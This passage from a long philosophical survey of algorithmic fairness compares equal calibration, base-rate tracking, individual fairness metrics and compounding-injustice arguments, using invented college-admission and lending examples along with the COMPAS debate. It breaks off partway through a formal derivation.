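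Another of Hedden's examples is harder to answer. It uses real borrowers and a calibrated score for default, and assigns the borrowers to two rooms at random. The score may well rely on other people's records, and the error rates may differ between the rooms. If judging borrowers by other people's records is wrong, it is equally wrong in both rooms, and equalizing the error rates would not fix it. So the use of other people's records does not seem to explain why unequal errors are troubling. They trouble us when society has a history of treating the groups badly.

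### A test that expects the gap

Benjamin Eva has proposed a criterion called base-rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, divides this into two demands, that the average scores differ by no more than the base rates do and that they differ by no less. The second demand means that understating an outcome gap can be unfair. For example, if women reoffend much less often than men, a tool that predicts similar rates for both is unfair to women.

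The stronger version of equal calibration guarantees base-rate tracking, because it makes each group's average score equal its base rate. The weaker version doesn't guarantee this. The college's exaggerated scores of 0.9 and 0.2 met the weaker version, but they would average 0.34 in A and 0.62 in B, turning a 16-point gap in outcomes into a 28-point gap in scores. Someone who accepts predictions that reflect outcome gaps can still object to scores that widen them. Because exaggerating everyone's chances in the same way can widen the gap between groups, the stronger version has a claim to be about fairness between groups as well as accuracy.

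Base-rate tracking is a weak test by itself because it compares only averages. If the college gave A's upper-band applicants 0.4 and A's lower-band applicants 0.5, A's average would still be 0.48 and the scores would pass, although they would rank A's weaker applicants above its stronger ones. Eva treats the criterion as necessary but not sufficient for fairness.

The impossibility theorems also apply to base-rate tracking. Stewart and colleagues proved that it conflicts with the two balance conditions unless base rates are equal or predictions are perfect. The same is true if we compare ratios instead of differences. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose another weaker form of calibration, called Spanning, which is compatible with the balance conditions in a wider range of cases.

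Fleisher doubts that even base-rate tracking is necessary. Suppose a city is deciding which houses to clear of lead paint, and Black homeowners' houses are more likely to contain it. Missing a contaminated house could poison a child, and clearing a safe one costs little, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. The scores fail both base-rate tracking and equal calibration, but the city has wronged nobody. A defender of calibration can reply that a 10 here is an instruction to clear the house rather than a prediction about it, and that calibration is a test for predictions.

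### Harmless gaps and gaps that begin elsewhere

People who accept an outcome gap in a score may do so for different reasons. Some think the gap itself is harmless. A medical condition can be much more common in one group than in another, and a test for it should give higher scores to the group that has it more often. The college's gap might also be harmless, for example if members of A leave early because employers offer them good jobs.

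Whether a gap is harmless depends on its cause, which can't be determined from calibration. The college's table would look the same whether members of A left for good jobs or because their schools had prepared them badly. Someone who calls the gap harmless therefore needs evidence from outside the scores. Fleisher thinks the evidence is against calling the racial gap in rearrest in the United States harmless, and attributes the gap to unfair social structures such as unequal economic opportunities and biased arrests.

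Others accept the gap in the scores but agree that it may be unjust. They locate the injustice in society, or in what institutions do with a prediction, and think an accurate prediction only reflects it. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If arrests were more frequent among Black people, an accurate forecast of arrests will be higher for them, whether a judge or an algorithm makes it. On this view, changing the algorithm to remove the difference distorts the forecast, and returning to human judgment only gives a less clear picture of the same past. Mayson adds that the data must fairly represent the crimes that matter, because otherwise courts have no basis for the prediction.

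Hedden illustrates the same view with congestion pricing. A charge for driving into a city at rush hour reduces traffic but takes a larger share of a poor driver's income. The city could exempt poor drivers, but that would complicate the scheme, and it would do better to keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners. In the same way, a society that wants accurate predictions and less inequality does not have to get both from the predictor. It can pay reparations, reform the courts or set different thresholds for different groups.

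A calculation by Chouldechova helps show how much a gap in outcomes depends on the decision made with the score. Suppose a court gives the longer of two penalties to everyone rated high risk and the shorter one to everyone else. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the penalties. In ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate was about 21 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. If a high-risk rating added a year in prison, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more, on average, than white defendants who did not. If it added a month of supervision, the difference would be about six days with the same scores.

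The difference could even benefit the group with more false positives. Fleisher describes an example from the philosopher Clinton Castro in which a high-risk rating brings a voucher for free anger-management counselling. Men have more false positives than women, so more of them get a voucher they did not need, and this seems perfectly fair. Mayson wants courts to respond to risk with support wherever they can.

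### Compounding an earlier injustice

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman's work on compounding injustice makes it harder to say that the injustice lies elsewhere. An institution can make an earlier wrong worse by treating its effects as a reason to treat the victims badly again. Suppose most of A's applicants are in the lower band because the state underfunded their schools. The college had no part in that, but it now rejects 80 of A's 100 applicants because of test results that the underfunding lowered, so they miss out on a degree as well as a decent schooling. The accuracy of the scores does not help, because accurate scores reflect the harm done by the schools, and the college rejects applicants on the basis of those scores.

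Fleisher argues that COMPAS perpetuates the effects of oppression and so compounds the injustice that Black communities have already suffered. This charge does not depend on anyone's hostility. Eidelson (2021) notes in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that predictive algorithms have no attitudes towards anyone, yet tend to forecast bad outcomes far more often for disadvantaged groups.

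Defenders of calibrated scores can reply that the rejection, not the score, compounds the injustice. The college could use the same scores to offer lower-band applicants a free preparatory year. Hellman's other work gives this reply some support. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) connects equal predictive accuracy with what we ought to believe, and Fleisher reports that Hellman connects error rates with what we ought to do. A duty not to compound injustice concerns what we ought to do, so someone can accept it and still want calibrated scores, partly because a college that wants to repair the damage needs to know how large it is.

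Defenders can also point out that ignoring the damage may hurt the people it was meant to help. If the college admitted lower-band applicants without extra support, 60% of them would leave without a degree, perhaps in debt. This risk is a reason to provide the support, but it does not show that rejecting them is fair.

These replies work best when whoever makes the score can leave the decision to someone better placed to make it justly, but often nobody like that is available. A company that sells a risk score to courts cannot reform sentencing, and it knows what the courts will do with the score. Hedden concedes that when a fair algorithm unavoidably has bad consequences for a disadvantaged group, there is sometimes good reason to change it or stop using it. So Hedden could agree with Hellman's followers that a court should abandon an accurate tool, though they would still disagree about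 whether the tool was unfair. That disagreement matters in practice because engineers should change unfair predictions, but if only the decisions are unfair, they should leave the predictions alone unless nobody can fix the decisions.

### Injustice in the prediction itself

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that injustice can lie in predictive models themselves, as well as in society and in decisions. They propose that, whatever decisions it leads to, a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged ones. They reason that people who build tools for representing the world, from cameras to medical research, tend to treat the better-off as the normal case. The tools then work worse for everyone else, which helps to sustain the injustice.

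A calibrated score can fail this test. Suppose that 20 of A's 80 lower-band applicants have a 0.85 chance of graduating and the other 60 have a 0.25 chance. The test results don't distinguish the two groups, but a teacher's report would, and the college never asks for one. Its scores are still calibrated, since 20 × 0.85 + 60 × 0.25 = 32 graduates, or 40% of the 80. But the college is overlooking 20 of its best applicants, all of them from A. If A is a disadvantaged group and the reports are easy to obtain, this is an injustice in the prediction that calibration does not reveal.

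The example also shows that the injustice does not lie in the outcome gap. Suppose the college starts asking for the reports, admits the twenty overlooked applicants, and fills the other 60 places by lottery from the 80 upper-band applicants, who all score 0.8. On average it then admits 35 applicants from A and 45 from B. The decision gap falls from 40 points to 10, and the expected number of graduates rises from 64 to 65. The outcome gap and the gap between the average scores both remain at 16 points. The college has made its predictions fairer without changing the gap that critics of calibrated scores usually point to. Defenders of calibrated scores can therefore accept Lazar and Stone's principle, as long as they stop treating calibration as proof that a prediction is just.

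The coin example is more disputed. Lazar and Stone accept that the original version contains no injustice, because the rooms differ through an innocent statistical accident and nothing is at stake. But they think it begins to look unfair if the game is repeated with real benefits and burdens, and more so if one room's members are already victims of systematic injustice. They object to Hedden's method of removing the features that cause injustice and then drawing conclusions about cases that have them. Hedden can answer that the example was meant only to show what fairness does not require in every case. This is correct, but it leaves open whether unequal errors are unfair in a particular courtroom.

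Lazar and Stone do not want engineers to use predictions to redesign society. They think adjusting a model to produce a preferred distribution of benefits could bypass democratic debate. They also think it would be circular to judge a prediction by the decisions it is supposed to justify. Their position on this point is close to Mayson's and Hedden's.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that track crime patterns, distribute harm unevenly between groups and operate amid structural injustice. It argues that the two nevertheless seem morally different, and that neither compounding injustice nor predictive justice fully explains why.

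### When a gap is evidence of unfairness

A gap in outcomes can be evidence of unfairness without itself being unfair. Hedden allows that failing one of the ten rejected criteria may be a sign that something is wrong, such as a score that relies on a stand-in for race. Fleisher goes further and treats all the statistical criteria, including equal calibration, only as evidence. A suspect's fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of guilt, although a guilty person may have worn gloves and an innocent one may have owned the weapon. Similarly, failing a criterion can give us reason to suspect unfairness, but further facts can remove that suspicion.

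The strength of the evidence depends on what we would expect to see if the score were fair. Once we know that the college's base rates are 48% and 64%, a 16-point gap between the average scores is no further evidence about the scores, because every score that meets the stronger version has that gap, including scores that fail to identify A's best applicants. The outcome gap may still be evidence about the schools. A 28-point gap between the average scores, however, would show that someone had exaggerated the applicants' chances. Unequal error rates would also be more suspicious if the base rates were equal. A fair score can still have unequal error rates in that case, as in the coin example, but Hedden thinks that real groups with equal base rates probably also have similar spreads of risk.

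Fleisher gives more weight to error rates in the case of COMPAS. Calibration is some evidence that the tool is fair, but false positives are people who may go to jail needlessly, and Fleisher thinks a fair system would impose that burden about equally on Black and white defendants. The unequal false positive rates can therefore outweigh the evidence from calibration. This argument is stronger as a claim about the whole justice system, including the causes of the different rearrest rates, than as a claim about the score alone, because given those rates, any imperfect tool with similar predictive values in both groups will have unequal error rates by Chouldechova's formula.

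The absence of a gap can also mislead. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still have been locking people up for crimes they had not committed and might never commit. Narayanan regards fairness measures as diagnostics at best, and disparities as possible symptoms of deeper problems in an institution. Smola and Smola prove that passing any finite list of statistical tests still leaves room for groups to differ in ways the tests do not cover. They call these remaining differences "residual unfairness". That term fits only if differences between groups are unfair, which people who accept outcome gaps dispute.

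If a gap is only evidence, removing it may fix nothing. Fleisher calls this news management. Suppose the college added 0.16 to the score of everyone in A. Upper-band applicants from A would have 0.96 and lower-band applicants 0.56, so both groups would average 0.64 and the gap would disappear. But the same 80 people would still have the highest scores, so the college would admit the same applicants as before, 20 from A and 60 from B.

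## Unadjusted individual fairness and what it protects

Unadjusted individual fairness forbids adding 0.16 to every score in group A, since two upper-band applicants with identical records would then score 0.96 and 0.80 only because they belong to different groups.

### The similarity condition

Dwork and colleagues state the requirement as an inequality:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is the distance between them under the similarity metric. The distance ranges from 0, for people who are alike in every way that matters for the task, to 1, for people who are completely different. M is the decision rule, Mx is the treatment x receives under that rule, and D is the distance between two treatments. The inequality must hold for every pair of people.

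Fleisher's *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021) illustrates unadjusted individual fairness with two college applicants who went to the same school and have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The metric leaves wealth out, so the distance between them is about 0.01. An algorithm trained on past admissions gives the wealthier applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other a 0.7 chance. The difference of 0.2 is twenty times what the condition allows.

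The treatments in this example are lotteries, which give each person a chance of admission instead of a definite yes or no. Without lotteries, two treatments would be either identical or completely different, so any two people less than 1 apart would need the same decision. Suppose applicants have test marks from 0 to 100 and each mark adds 0.01 to the distance. Applicants with 59 and 60 would need the same decision, as would those with 60 and 61, and so on until everyone from 0 to 100 had the same decision. With lotteries, the chance of admission can rise by one percentage point per mark.

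Sharp cut-offs are therefore often impossible. Fleisher reports Johnson and Jordan's objection that a similar principle in law would forbid a minimum driving age. Whether the invented college can use a sharp cut-off depends on the metric. If the two bands are 1 apart, the college may admit the whole upper band and nobody else. If the distance between two applicants is instead the difference in their chances of graduating, the bands are 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 apart, so the chances of admission can differ by at most 40 percentage points. To get the most graduates from its 80 places, the college would then have to give each upper-band applicant a 64% chance of admission and each lower-band applicant a 24% chance. It would expect about 52 graduates instead of 64.

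Under this second metric, the decision gap would be 16 points, the same as the outcome gap. Eva argues that the similarity condition is closely related to base-rate tracking, the group criterion that compares gaps in average scores with gaps in base rates.

Dwork and colleagues also consider measuring D by the ratio between two people's chances. This measure is stricter when the good being distributed is rare. For example, chances of 2% and 1% are only one percentage point apart, but the first is double the second.

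The condition limits which rules a decision-maker may use but doesn't choose among them. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a metric for creditworthiness, which one advertiser might use to reach people with good credit and another to reach people with poor credit. They don't trust the decision-maker to supply the metric. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision.

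Individual fairness is unadjusted when it uses what Binns calls a "raw" metric, which compares records without adjusting them. Two upper-band applicants are therefore at distance 0 even if one went to a well-funded school and the other did not.

### Never favouring the less qualified

A similarity metric measures how different two people are, but not which of them is better qualified. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) proposed a version of individual fairness that accounts for this. One person may have a higher chance of selection than another only if their expected outcome is better. Equally qualified people must therefore have equal chances.

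Neither version implies the other. If one applicant has a 0.81 chance of graduating and another has 0.80, the merit version lets the college admit the first for certain and reject the second. The similarity condition forbids this if the two are 0.01 apart. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, the similarity condition lets the college give the weaker one a 55% chance of admission and the stronger one 50%, which the merit version forbids.

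The table applies both versions to six policies the college might adopt. When a policy gives a band fewer places than it has applicants, the college draws lots.

| Policy | Similar treatment, bands 1 apart | Similar treatment, bands 0.4 apart | Merit version | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the whole upper band | Yes | No | Yes | 64 |
| Give 40 places to each group, upper band first | No | No | No | 56 |
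| Hold a lottery with chances of 64% and 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes | 52 |
| Hold an equal lottery among all 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 45 |
| Hold a lottery among the lower band only | Yes | No | No | 32 |
| Reject everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

Joseph and colleagues designed their rule for lenders and others who learn from their own decisions. A bank finds out who repays only by lending. Under the rule, it must not favour anyone while it is still unsure who is the better risk, which slows its learning. In the simplest case, applicants fall into k categories and the bank can't tell people within a category apart. Without the rule, the bank needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to k before it chooses much better than by guessing. With the rule, it needs a number proportional to k³. For ten categories, ignoring constant factors, that means 1,000 rounds instead of 10.

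The rule doesn't require equal rates of selection. Joseph and colleagues say that a bank may lend less to a less creditworthy group, as long as it never favors a less creditworthy applicant over a more creditworthy one. The rule also doesn't need groups. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) extends it to a single large pool of applicants whose group membership the algorithm doesn't know.

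The merit version can also conflict with taking records at face value. Joseph and colleagues point out that the same test score may predict less success in a wealthy population that pays for tutors than in a working-class one that does not. Given two applicants with the same score, one from each population, the merit version would then favour the working-class applicant, while a metric based on the score alone would treat them as identical. Fleisher objects that merit partly reflects oppression, so a rule that follows merit is likely to reproduce the biases that fairness research is meant to reduce.

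### Three complaints from applicants

Unadjusted individual fairness appeals to people for several reasons, and a policy can respect one of them while violating another.

One consideration is that **like cases should be treated alike**. Suppose Ines, from group A, and Jakob, from group B, are both in the upper band, and the college admits Jakob and rejects Ines. Ines can complain about the difference even if neither had a right to a place. The college could answer the complaint by giving them equal chances or by rejecting both.

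Another consideration is that **nobody should lose a place to someone less qualified**. Suppose the college reserves 40 places for each group, and Jakob misses out while Lena, a lower-band applicant from group A, gets in. Jakob and Lena are not alike, so Jakob can't object that like cases were treated differently. If the distance between the bands is 1, the similarity condition would even let the college admit only lower-band applicants.

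The merit version protects Jakob, but less than Jakob might want. It compares applicants' chances of a place, and Jakob's chance under this plan (67%) was higher than Lena's (25%). The plan fails the merit version because Ines, who is no better qualified than Jakob, was certain of a place. An equal lottery would pass, even though many upper-band applicants would lose places to lower-band ones. Only admitting the whole upper band would fully answer Jakob's complaint.

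The remaining consideration is that **people should be held responsible for their choices**. Omar and Pia are equally able, go to the same school and are both offered a free preparatory course. Pia takes the course and reaches the upper band. Omar spends the time playing football and ends up in the lower band. Binns connects cases like this with luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they come from bad luck but not when they come from free choices with foreseeable results. On this view, Omar has no grounds to complain about being rejected.

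Now suppose Omar skipped the course to earn money for the family's rent. Both records are unchanged, and Pia still has the better chance of graduating and the same objection to losing a place to Omar. But the college can no longer say that Omar simply chose to be worse off. An unadjusted metric gives the same result in both cases, so using it holds people responsible for their choices only when those choices explain the differences between their records.

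Even a free choice may not justify the disadvantage that follows from it. Binns notes that some philosophers think people who give up a lucrative career to help others should not end up much worse off for it. Someone who studied less to care for a younger brother could make a similar claim. Egalitarians also disagree about natural talent, since some think it is fair for people to benefit from it even though nobody chooses it.

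### Deciding which likenesses matter

The principle that like cases should be treated alike goes back to Aristotle. In the 1980s, the legal scholar Peter Westen pressed the well-known objection that the principle is empty until someone specifies which similarities count. Any two applicants are alike in some ways and different in others. Ines and Jakob are alike if only test results matter and different if group membership matters too, and the principle gives no way to decide which is right.

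Fleisher imagines a university that trains an algorithm on its past decisions, which favoured white applicants. The algorithm learns the same preference, and it predicts success well because racism at the university holds its black students back. It would satisfy the similarity condition under a metric that treats race as a relevant difference, but not under one that ignores race. Choosing between these metrics requires a moral judgement that the condition doesn't supply. Fleisher concludes that the condition can't define fairness, since anyone who uses it must already know which differences it is fair to consider.

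The condition is still useful. As Fleisher allows, a metric can collect many separate moral judgements, and the condition can then detect decisions that violate them. For example, once the college has agreed that family wealth is irrelevant, it has to explain or remove the difference between the applicants' chances of 0.9 and 0.7. But the objection means that an unadjusted metric isn't neutral, because taking records as they stand is a judgement that whatever lies behind them, such as a poor school or a paid tutor, should not count.

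Fleisher also objects to what the condition permits and questions whether anyone can build the metric it needs. A college that rejects everyone treats similar people similarly, yet capable applicants could rightly call this unfair. The same is true if the makers of a risk score raise everyone's score by the same amount for no reason. A college has a motive not to reject everyone, because it wants graduates, but a court that fears blame for releasing the wrong person may have no such motive to keep risk scores down. Fleisher therefore regards similar treatment as at best necessary for fairness, not sufficient.

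Some values may also be impossible to put on one scale. In Fleisher's example, an admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who has done charity work, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes a test and gains 20 points, but the committee is still undecided. Suppose a metric measures how far each applicant is from an ideal student. If being undecided means that Bridget and Claire are equally far from the ideal, Claire must be at the same distance before and after the retake. But the retake brought her closer, so no set of numbers can satisfy both requirements.

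This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an exact metric. It matters less for the similarity condition, which only limits how far apart treatments can be. If the metric puts Claire 0.01 closer to the ideal student, the limit on how differently the college may treat them falls by only one percentage point. Larger disagreements about how to weigh charity against science would matter much more.

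### Treating people as individuals

Some people prefer individual fairness because they want institutions to treat people as individuals, an ideal that Binns calls individual justice. The ideal has roots in Aristotle, who thought that general rules could not settle every question about human behaviour. German law calls it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case.

Binns argues that individual fairness doesn't achieve this ideal. Suppose a lower-band applicant had influenza on the day of the test. The college's records contain only the band, so the metric puts this applicant at distance 0 from everyone else in the lower band. The score of 0.4 comes from earlier students with the same result. The college has still generalised about a group, but one defined by test result instead of race or sex. More detailed records would make these groups smaller, but the college would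 still judge applicants by what similar people did.

An admissions officer could take the illness into account after reading a letter about it, even if nobody had planned for such a case. Binns thinks this kind of judgement is deeply impractical for an algorithm, whose inputs must be specified in advance. Anyone who objects to all generalisation should therefore object to individual fairness as well as group fairness, and perhaps to using predictions at all.

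Individual fairness may still be individual in another sense. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that fairness measures should rest on comparisons, and that finite evidence should be enough to show any failure of individual fairness. For example, two applicants with nearly identical records but very different chances can show that a rule is unfair without any statistics about their groups.

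### Learning a metric from people's judgements

Individual fairness has not been widely used because there is no agreed metric for how similar two people are. One response is to ask experts to compare people and then infer the metric from their answers. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions of the form "is this person more similar to the second person or the third?", which are easier to answer than questions about exactly how similar two people are.

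The method allows for mistakes, which are more likely when a comparison is close. If the squared distances to the second and third person are 1 and 2, an expert will correctly choose the second about 73% of the time, compared with about 98% if they are 1 and 5. The algorithm starts with a rough estimate of the metric and improves it step by step until it fits the answers as well as possible. Olson and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true metric as the number of people grows, provided the answers follow the pattern above and the metric has a certain mathematical form.

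They tested the method on two artificial datasets and three real ones (employment, credit card default and diabetes). For each dataset, they invented a true metric, simulated experts' answers and trained a model to be fair under the learned metric. They then measured how much worse the model performed when they changed people's data in ways that are small under the metric. The results under the learned and true metrics differed by less than 1% on all five datasets.

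Each artificial dataset had 120 people, and the simulated experts answered about half of all possible questions, or roughly 840,000, far more than a real panel could answer. The simulated experts made only random mistakes, but Fleisher worries about mistakes that many judges share, such as an unconscious bias against one group. Asking more people averages out random mistakes but not shared ones, so a method that recovers the judges' metric accurately will recover their bias too. Fleisher recommends checking the results with group criteria, which can reveal biases that appear only when many decisions are considered together.

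### What lay people judge fair

To learn which fairness criteria the public prefers, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked 200 people in the United States how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants (*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*). Each participant saw one of four pairs of repayment rates: 55% and 50%, 70% and 40%, 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%. They then rated the fairness of three options from 1 to 9: giving all the money to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting it equally, and dividing it in proportion to the rates.

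Participants rated the proportional division fairer than the equal one for all four pairs, and fairer than giving everything to the better applicant for the two pairs with the closest rates. When the rates were 55% and 50%, they also preferred an equal split to giving one applicant everything. These answers fit the idea that treatment should vary gradually with the record. Saxena and colleagues call the proportional division "calibrated fairness", but it is unrelated to equal calibration across groups.

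A second experiment, with 1,800 people, added the applicants' race. The proportional division remained the most popular overall. But for the two pairs with the largest gaps in repayment rate, participants rated giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate above an equal split only when that applicant was black. Race therefore affected their judgements, which is hard to reconcile with a metric that leaves race out.

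Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, reported a result less favourable to unadjusted records. Each participant compared up to 20 pairs of algorithms and chose the more discriminatory one in each pair, after seeing both algorithms' predictions for ten people and each person's race, sex and actual outcome. One hundred people judged predictions of crime and another hundred judged those of skin cancer. Statistical parity best matched the choices of 80% of participants in the crime study and 73% in the cancer study. Equal rates of error among positive predictions, which is part of predictive parity, was the best match for only 2% and 0%.

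These results are weak evidence about individual fairness, because participants never saw the records behind the predictions and could not judge who was similar to whom. Statistical parity is also the easiest criterion to check by eye. Srivastava and colleagues tried to allow for this by calculating the measures for another 20 people in each scenario. Parity still matched 17 of the 20 in the crime scenario, but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario.

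*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) found that information about group differences strongly influenced participants' judgements. Participants tended to judge a gap relative to a starting point and did not always treat equality as the goal.

None of these studies can show which criterion is right. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that research of this kind is presented as descriptive but relies on the assumption that people are good judges of fairness. The studies are better evidence about which policies the public would accept.

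They can also show what people look for in a record. In *Effort-aware Fairness*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 149 people to compare defendants' arrests or households' incomes over four years. Some pairs had similar totals but opposite trends. Participants' ratings of overall similarity correlated more strongly with the trend (0.71 for arrests and 0.79 for income) than with the total (0.50 and 0.65). The trend also better predicted how differently they scored two people's risk.

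A metric could include trends and remain unadjusted, since trends are part of the record. Nguyen and colleagues also want to give more credit for the same improvement to people who faced greater disadvantage, such as childhood poverty. Their experiment tested only the trend, so it doesn't show whether participants would have agreed with giving this extra credit.

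## The argument that equal calibration protects the same considerations

Binns argues that anyone with good reason to compare people on their unadjusted records has an equally good reason to accept equal calibration. Binns uses two examples, a college and a bank. In both, one group does better than another, and the institution has to decide what it believes caused the difference.

### The college and the bank

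In Binns's college, applicants from group B have higher test scores than applicants from group A and graduate more often. One possible explanation is that A's applicants face more adversity, so the same test score takes them more effort. Another is that the difference comes from personal choices. Perhaps members of B spend more time on their applications and study harder after they arrive. Binns thinks a college that accepts the second explanation can use either an individual fairness measure that leaves test scores alone or equal calibration. The case for equal calibration has five steps:

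1. The differences between the groups come from their members' choices.
2. People can fairly bear the results of their own choices, so the records need no correction.
3. Equal calibration lets a predictor favour B on average, as long as B's members really do graduate more often. It therefore does not push the college to correct the records.
4. Higher test scores go with higher graduation rates.
5. So an applicant from B is unlikely, other things being equal, to lose a place to a less qualified applicant from A.

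The first two steps are also the argument for unadjusted individual fairness, which is why Binns groups the two measures. The last step answers the complaint that led Dwork and colleagues to propose individual fairness, that a college might pass over better-qualified people to achieve parity.

In the bank example, men have repaid their loans more often than women. Binns based the example on a public set of German credit records, in which women received the favourable label 11 percentage points less often than men. The bank might find that its clerks were more lenient about men's deadlines, or that more of the women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. Or it might find no unjust cause and hold the borrowers responsible for the difference, though Binns admits that this may be implausible. The bank would then treat a man and a woman with the same repayment record as alike. It could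 also use equal calibration, because an equally calibrated model is unlikely to score a woman above a man, other things being equal, "if they both have equal repayment rates".

### Two assumptions and four criteria

Binns matches each assumption about the cause of a gap with one individual measure and one group measure:

| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
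| Personal choices | Unadjusted individual fairness | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Adjusted individual fairness | Statistical parity |

Most researchers have studied the conflict between unadjusted individual fairness and statistical parity. But adjusted individual fairness conflicts with equal calibration in the same way, and there the group measure allows the gap between groups. Two group measures can also conflict. Binns interprets the COMPAS dispute as such a conflict, in which equal false positive rates reflect the assumption that bias caused the racial gap and equal calibration reflects the assumption that the gap is harmless. Binns concludes that the real disagreement is about these assumptions, and that an institution should settle them before choosing a measure.

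This changes how a college should answer a rejected applicant from B who has a higher test score than someone it admitted from A. If the college believes that the test understates the ability of A's applicants, it will deny that the rejected applicant was better qualified. The applicant can dispute that belief, but cannot accept it and still complain about the raw scores. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) similarly observes that people who assume that groups are equal have the same moral reason for their individual measures as for their group measures.

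Binns treats the two assumptions as equivalent to a pair that Friedler and colleagues described earlier. They distinguish the traits an institution would ideally use from the records it can obtain. A college might want students with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but it can see only how applicants answer a survey about grit. The college therefore has to assume something about how the records relate to the traits.

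One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records reflect the traits accurately, so some combination of test scores and school grades correctly compares applicants' real ability. The other, "we're all equal", is that every group has nearly the same distribution of the relevant traits. Any large difference between the groups' records must then come from structural bias, which distorts comparisons between groups more than comparisons within them. A college might make the second assumption even if it doesn't believe it is factually true, because it thinks applicants should not suffer for things outside their control, such as the quality of the local school.

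Under the first assumption, individual fairness is easy to guarantee. Suppose measurement changes the distance between any two people by at most 0.01, and the decision rule changes it by at most another 0.02. Two applicants whose real abilities are 0.05 apart will then receive treatments at most 0.08 apart. If the records are systematically biased, the college cannot guarantee this, because it cannot tell which applicants are really similar.

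Friedler and colleagues matched individual fairness with the first assumption and group fairness with the second. They called group measures unfair under the first assumption, but they had in mind only measures that aim at similar decisions for every group. Binns points out that equal calibration is a group measure suited to the first assumption and that an adjusted metric is an individual measure suited to the second.

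One assumption is about the records and the other is about the groups, so they are not opposites. Both are true if accurate records show that the groups are equal, and both are false if the groups differ in ability and the records exaggerate the difference. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, consider neither realistic and propose a range between them, in which some fixed fraction of the recorded gap is real. If half of the invented college's 16-point gap in graduation were real, the groups would differ by 8 points in what the college cares about. Binns likewise describes the two explanations as ends of a spectrum, but the table covers only the ends.

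### What the qualifications assume

Binns argues from examples and presents the conclusion only as likely. Loi and Heitz warn that examples in which fairness requires calibration do not generalize, since fairness may require it in one case and not in another. Whether Binns's conclusion generalizes depends on three qualifications in the argument.

In the college example, Binns assumes a "positive monotonic relationship" between test scores and graduation, meaning that graduation rates rise with test scores. Without this assumption, a calibrated score could rank applicants in a different order from their test results. Suppose that applicants with the highest test results graduate only 60% of the time, because many transfer to more famous colleges, while those just below them graduate 80% of the time. A predictor of graduation would rank the top scorers second, so one of them from B could lose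 a place to someone from A with a lower test result. The assumption ensures that "better qualified" means the same thing whether the college looks at test results or chances of graduating.

Binns's fifth step requires a single relationship between test scores and graduation rates that holds for everyone. It is not enough for graduation rates to rise with test scores within each group, because they could still be higher in A than in B at every test score. A calibrated score might then favour an applicant from A over one from B whose test result was the same or even slightly better.

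The phrase "other things being equal" also has to cover two assumptions. The first is that the college applies the same threshold to everyone. The complaint is about who gets a place, and equal calibration applies only to scores. If the invented college reserves 40 places for each group, its scores remain perfectly calibrated, yet Jakob can be rejected while Lena, who has a weaker record, gets in. The second assumption is that the predictor uses the records well, including the test results, because a score can be calibrated without using them. These two assumptions provide most of the protection for better-qualified applicants. Equal calibration adds a check that the predictor is not overrating one group.

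The bank example has a different problem, because "equal repayment rates" could refer to two people or to two groups. Suppose a man and a woman have each repaid nine of their last ten loans. Their own records are equal, but men and women with such records may still repay their next loan at different rates. If women with this record repay more often, a calibrated model may well score the woman higher. If the phrase instead refers to all men and all women, it contradicts the example, in which men repay more often. Even if the overall rates were equal, only the groups' average scores would have to match, and the bank could still score these two borrowers very differently.

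On a third reading, men and women with the same record repay future loans at the same rate. This makes Binns's claim true of any accurate model, but it is a substantial assumption about borrowers that neither equal calibration nor the absence of injustice guarantees.

Hu's objection that people belong to many groups at once is also a reason to be careful about inferring a person's risk from a group's rate. In one of Hu's examples, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs for 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds, but for 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. The scores are equally calibrated by race and by age, but this does not determine which of these rates applies to Emily.

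### When one score meets both criteria

The third reading of "equal repayment rates" leads to a condition under which Binns's claim can be proved. As before, G is a person's group and Y is their recorded outcome. Let X be their record, and let the score be

S = E[Y | X],

the average outcome among people with the same record. Since Y is either 0 or 1, this average is also the chance of the outcome. Suppose that group membership adds nothing to the record as a predictor, so that for every record x and every group g in which it occurs,

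P(Y = 1 | X = x, G = g) = P(Y = 1 | X = x).

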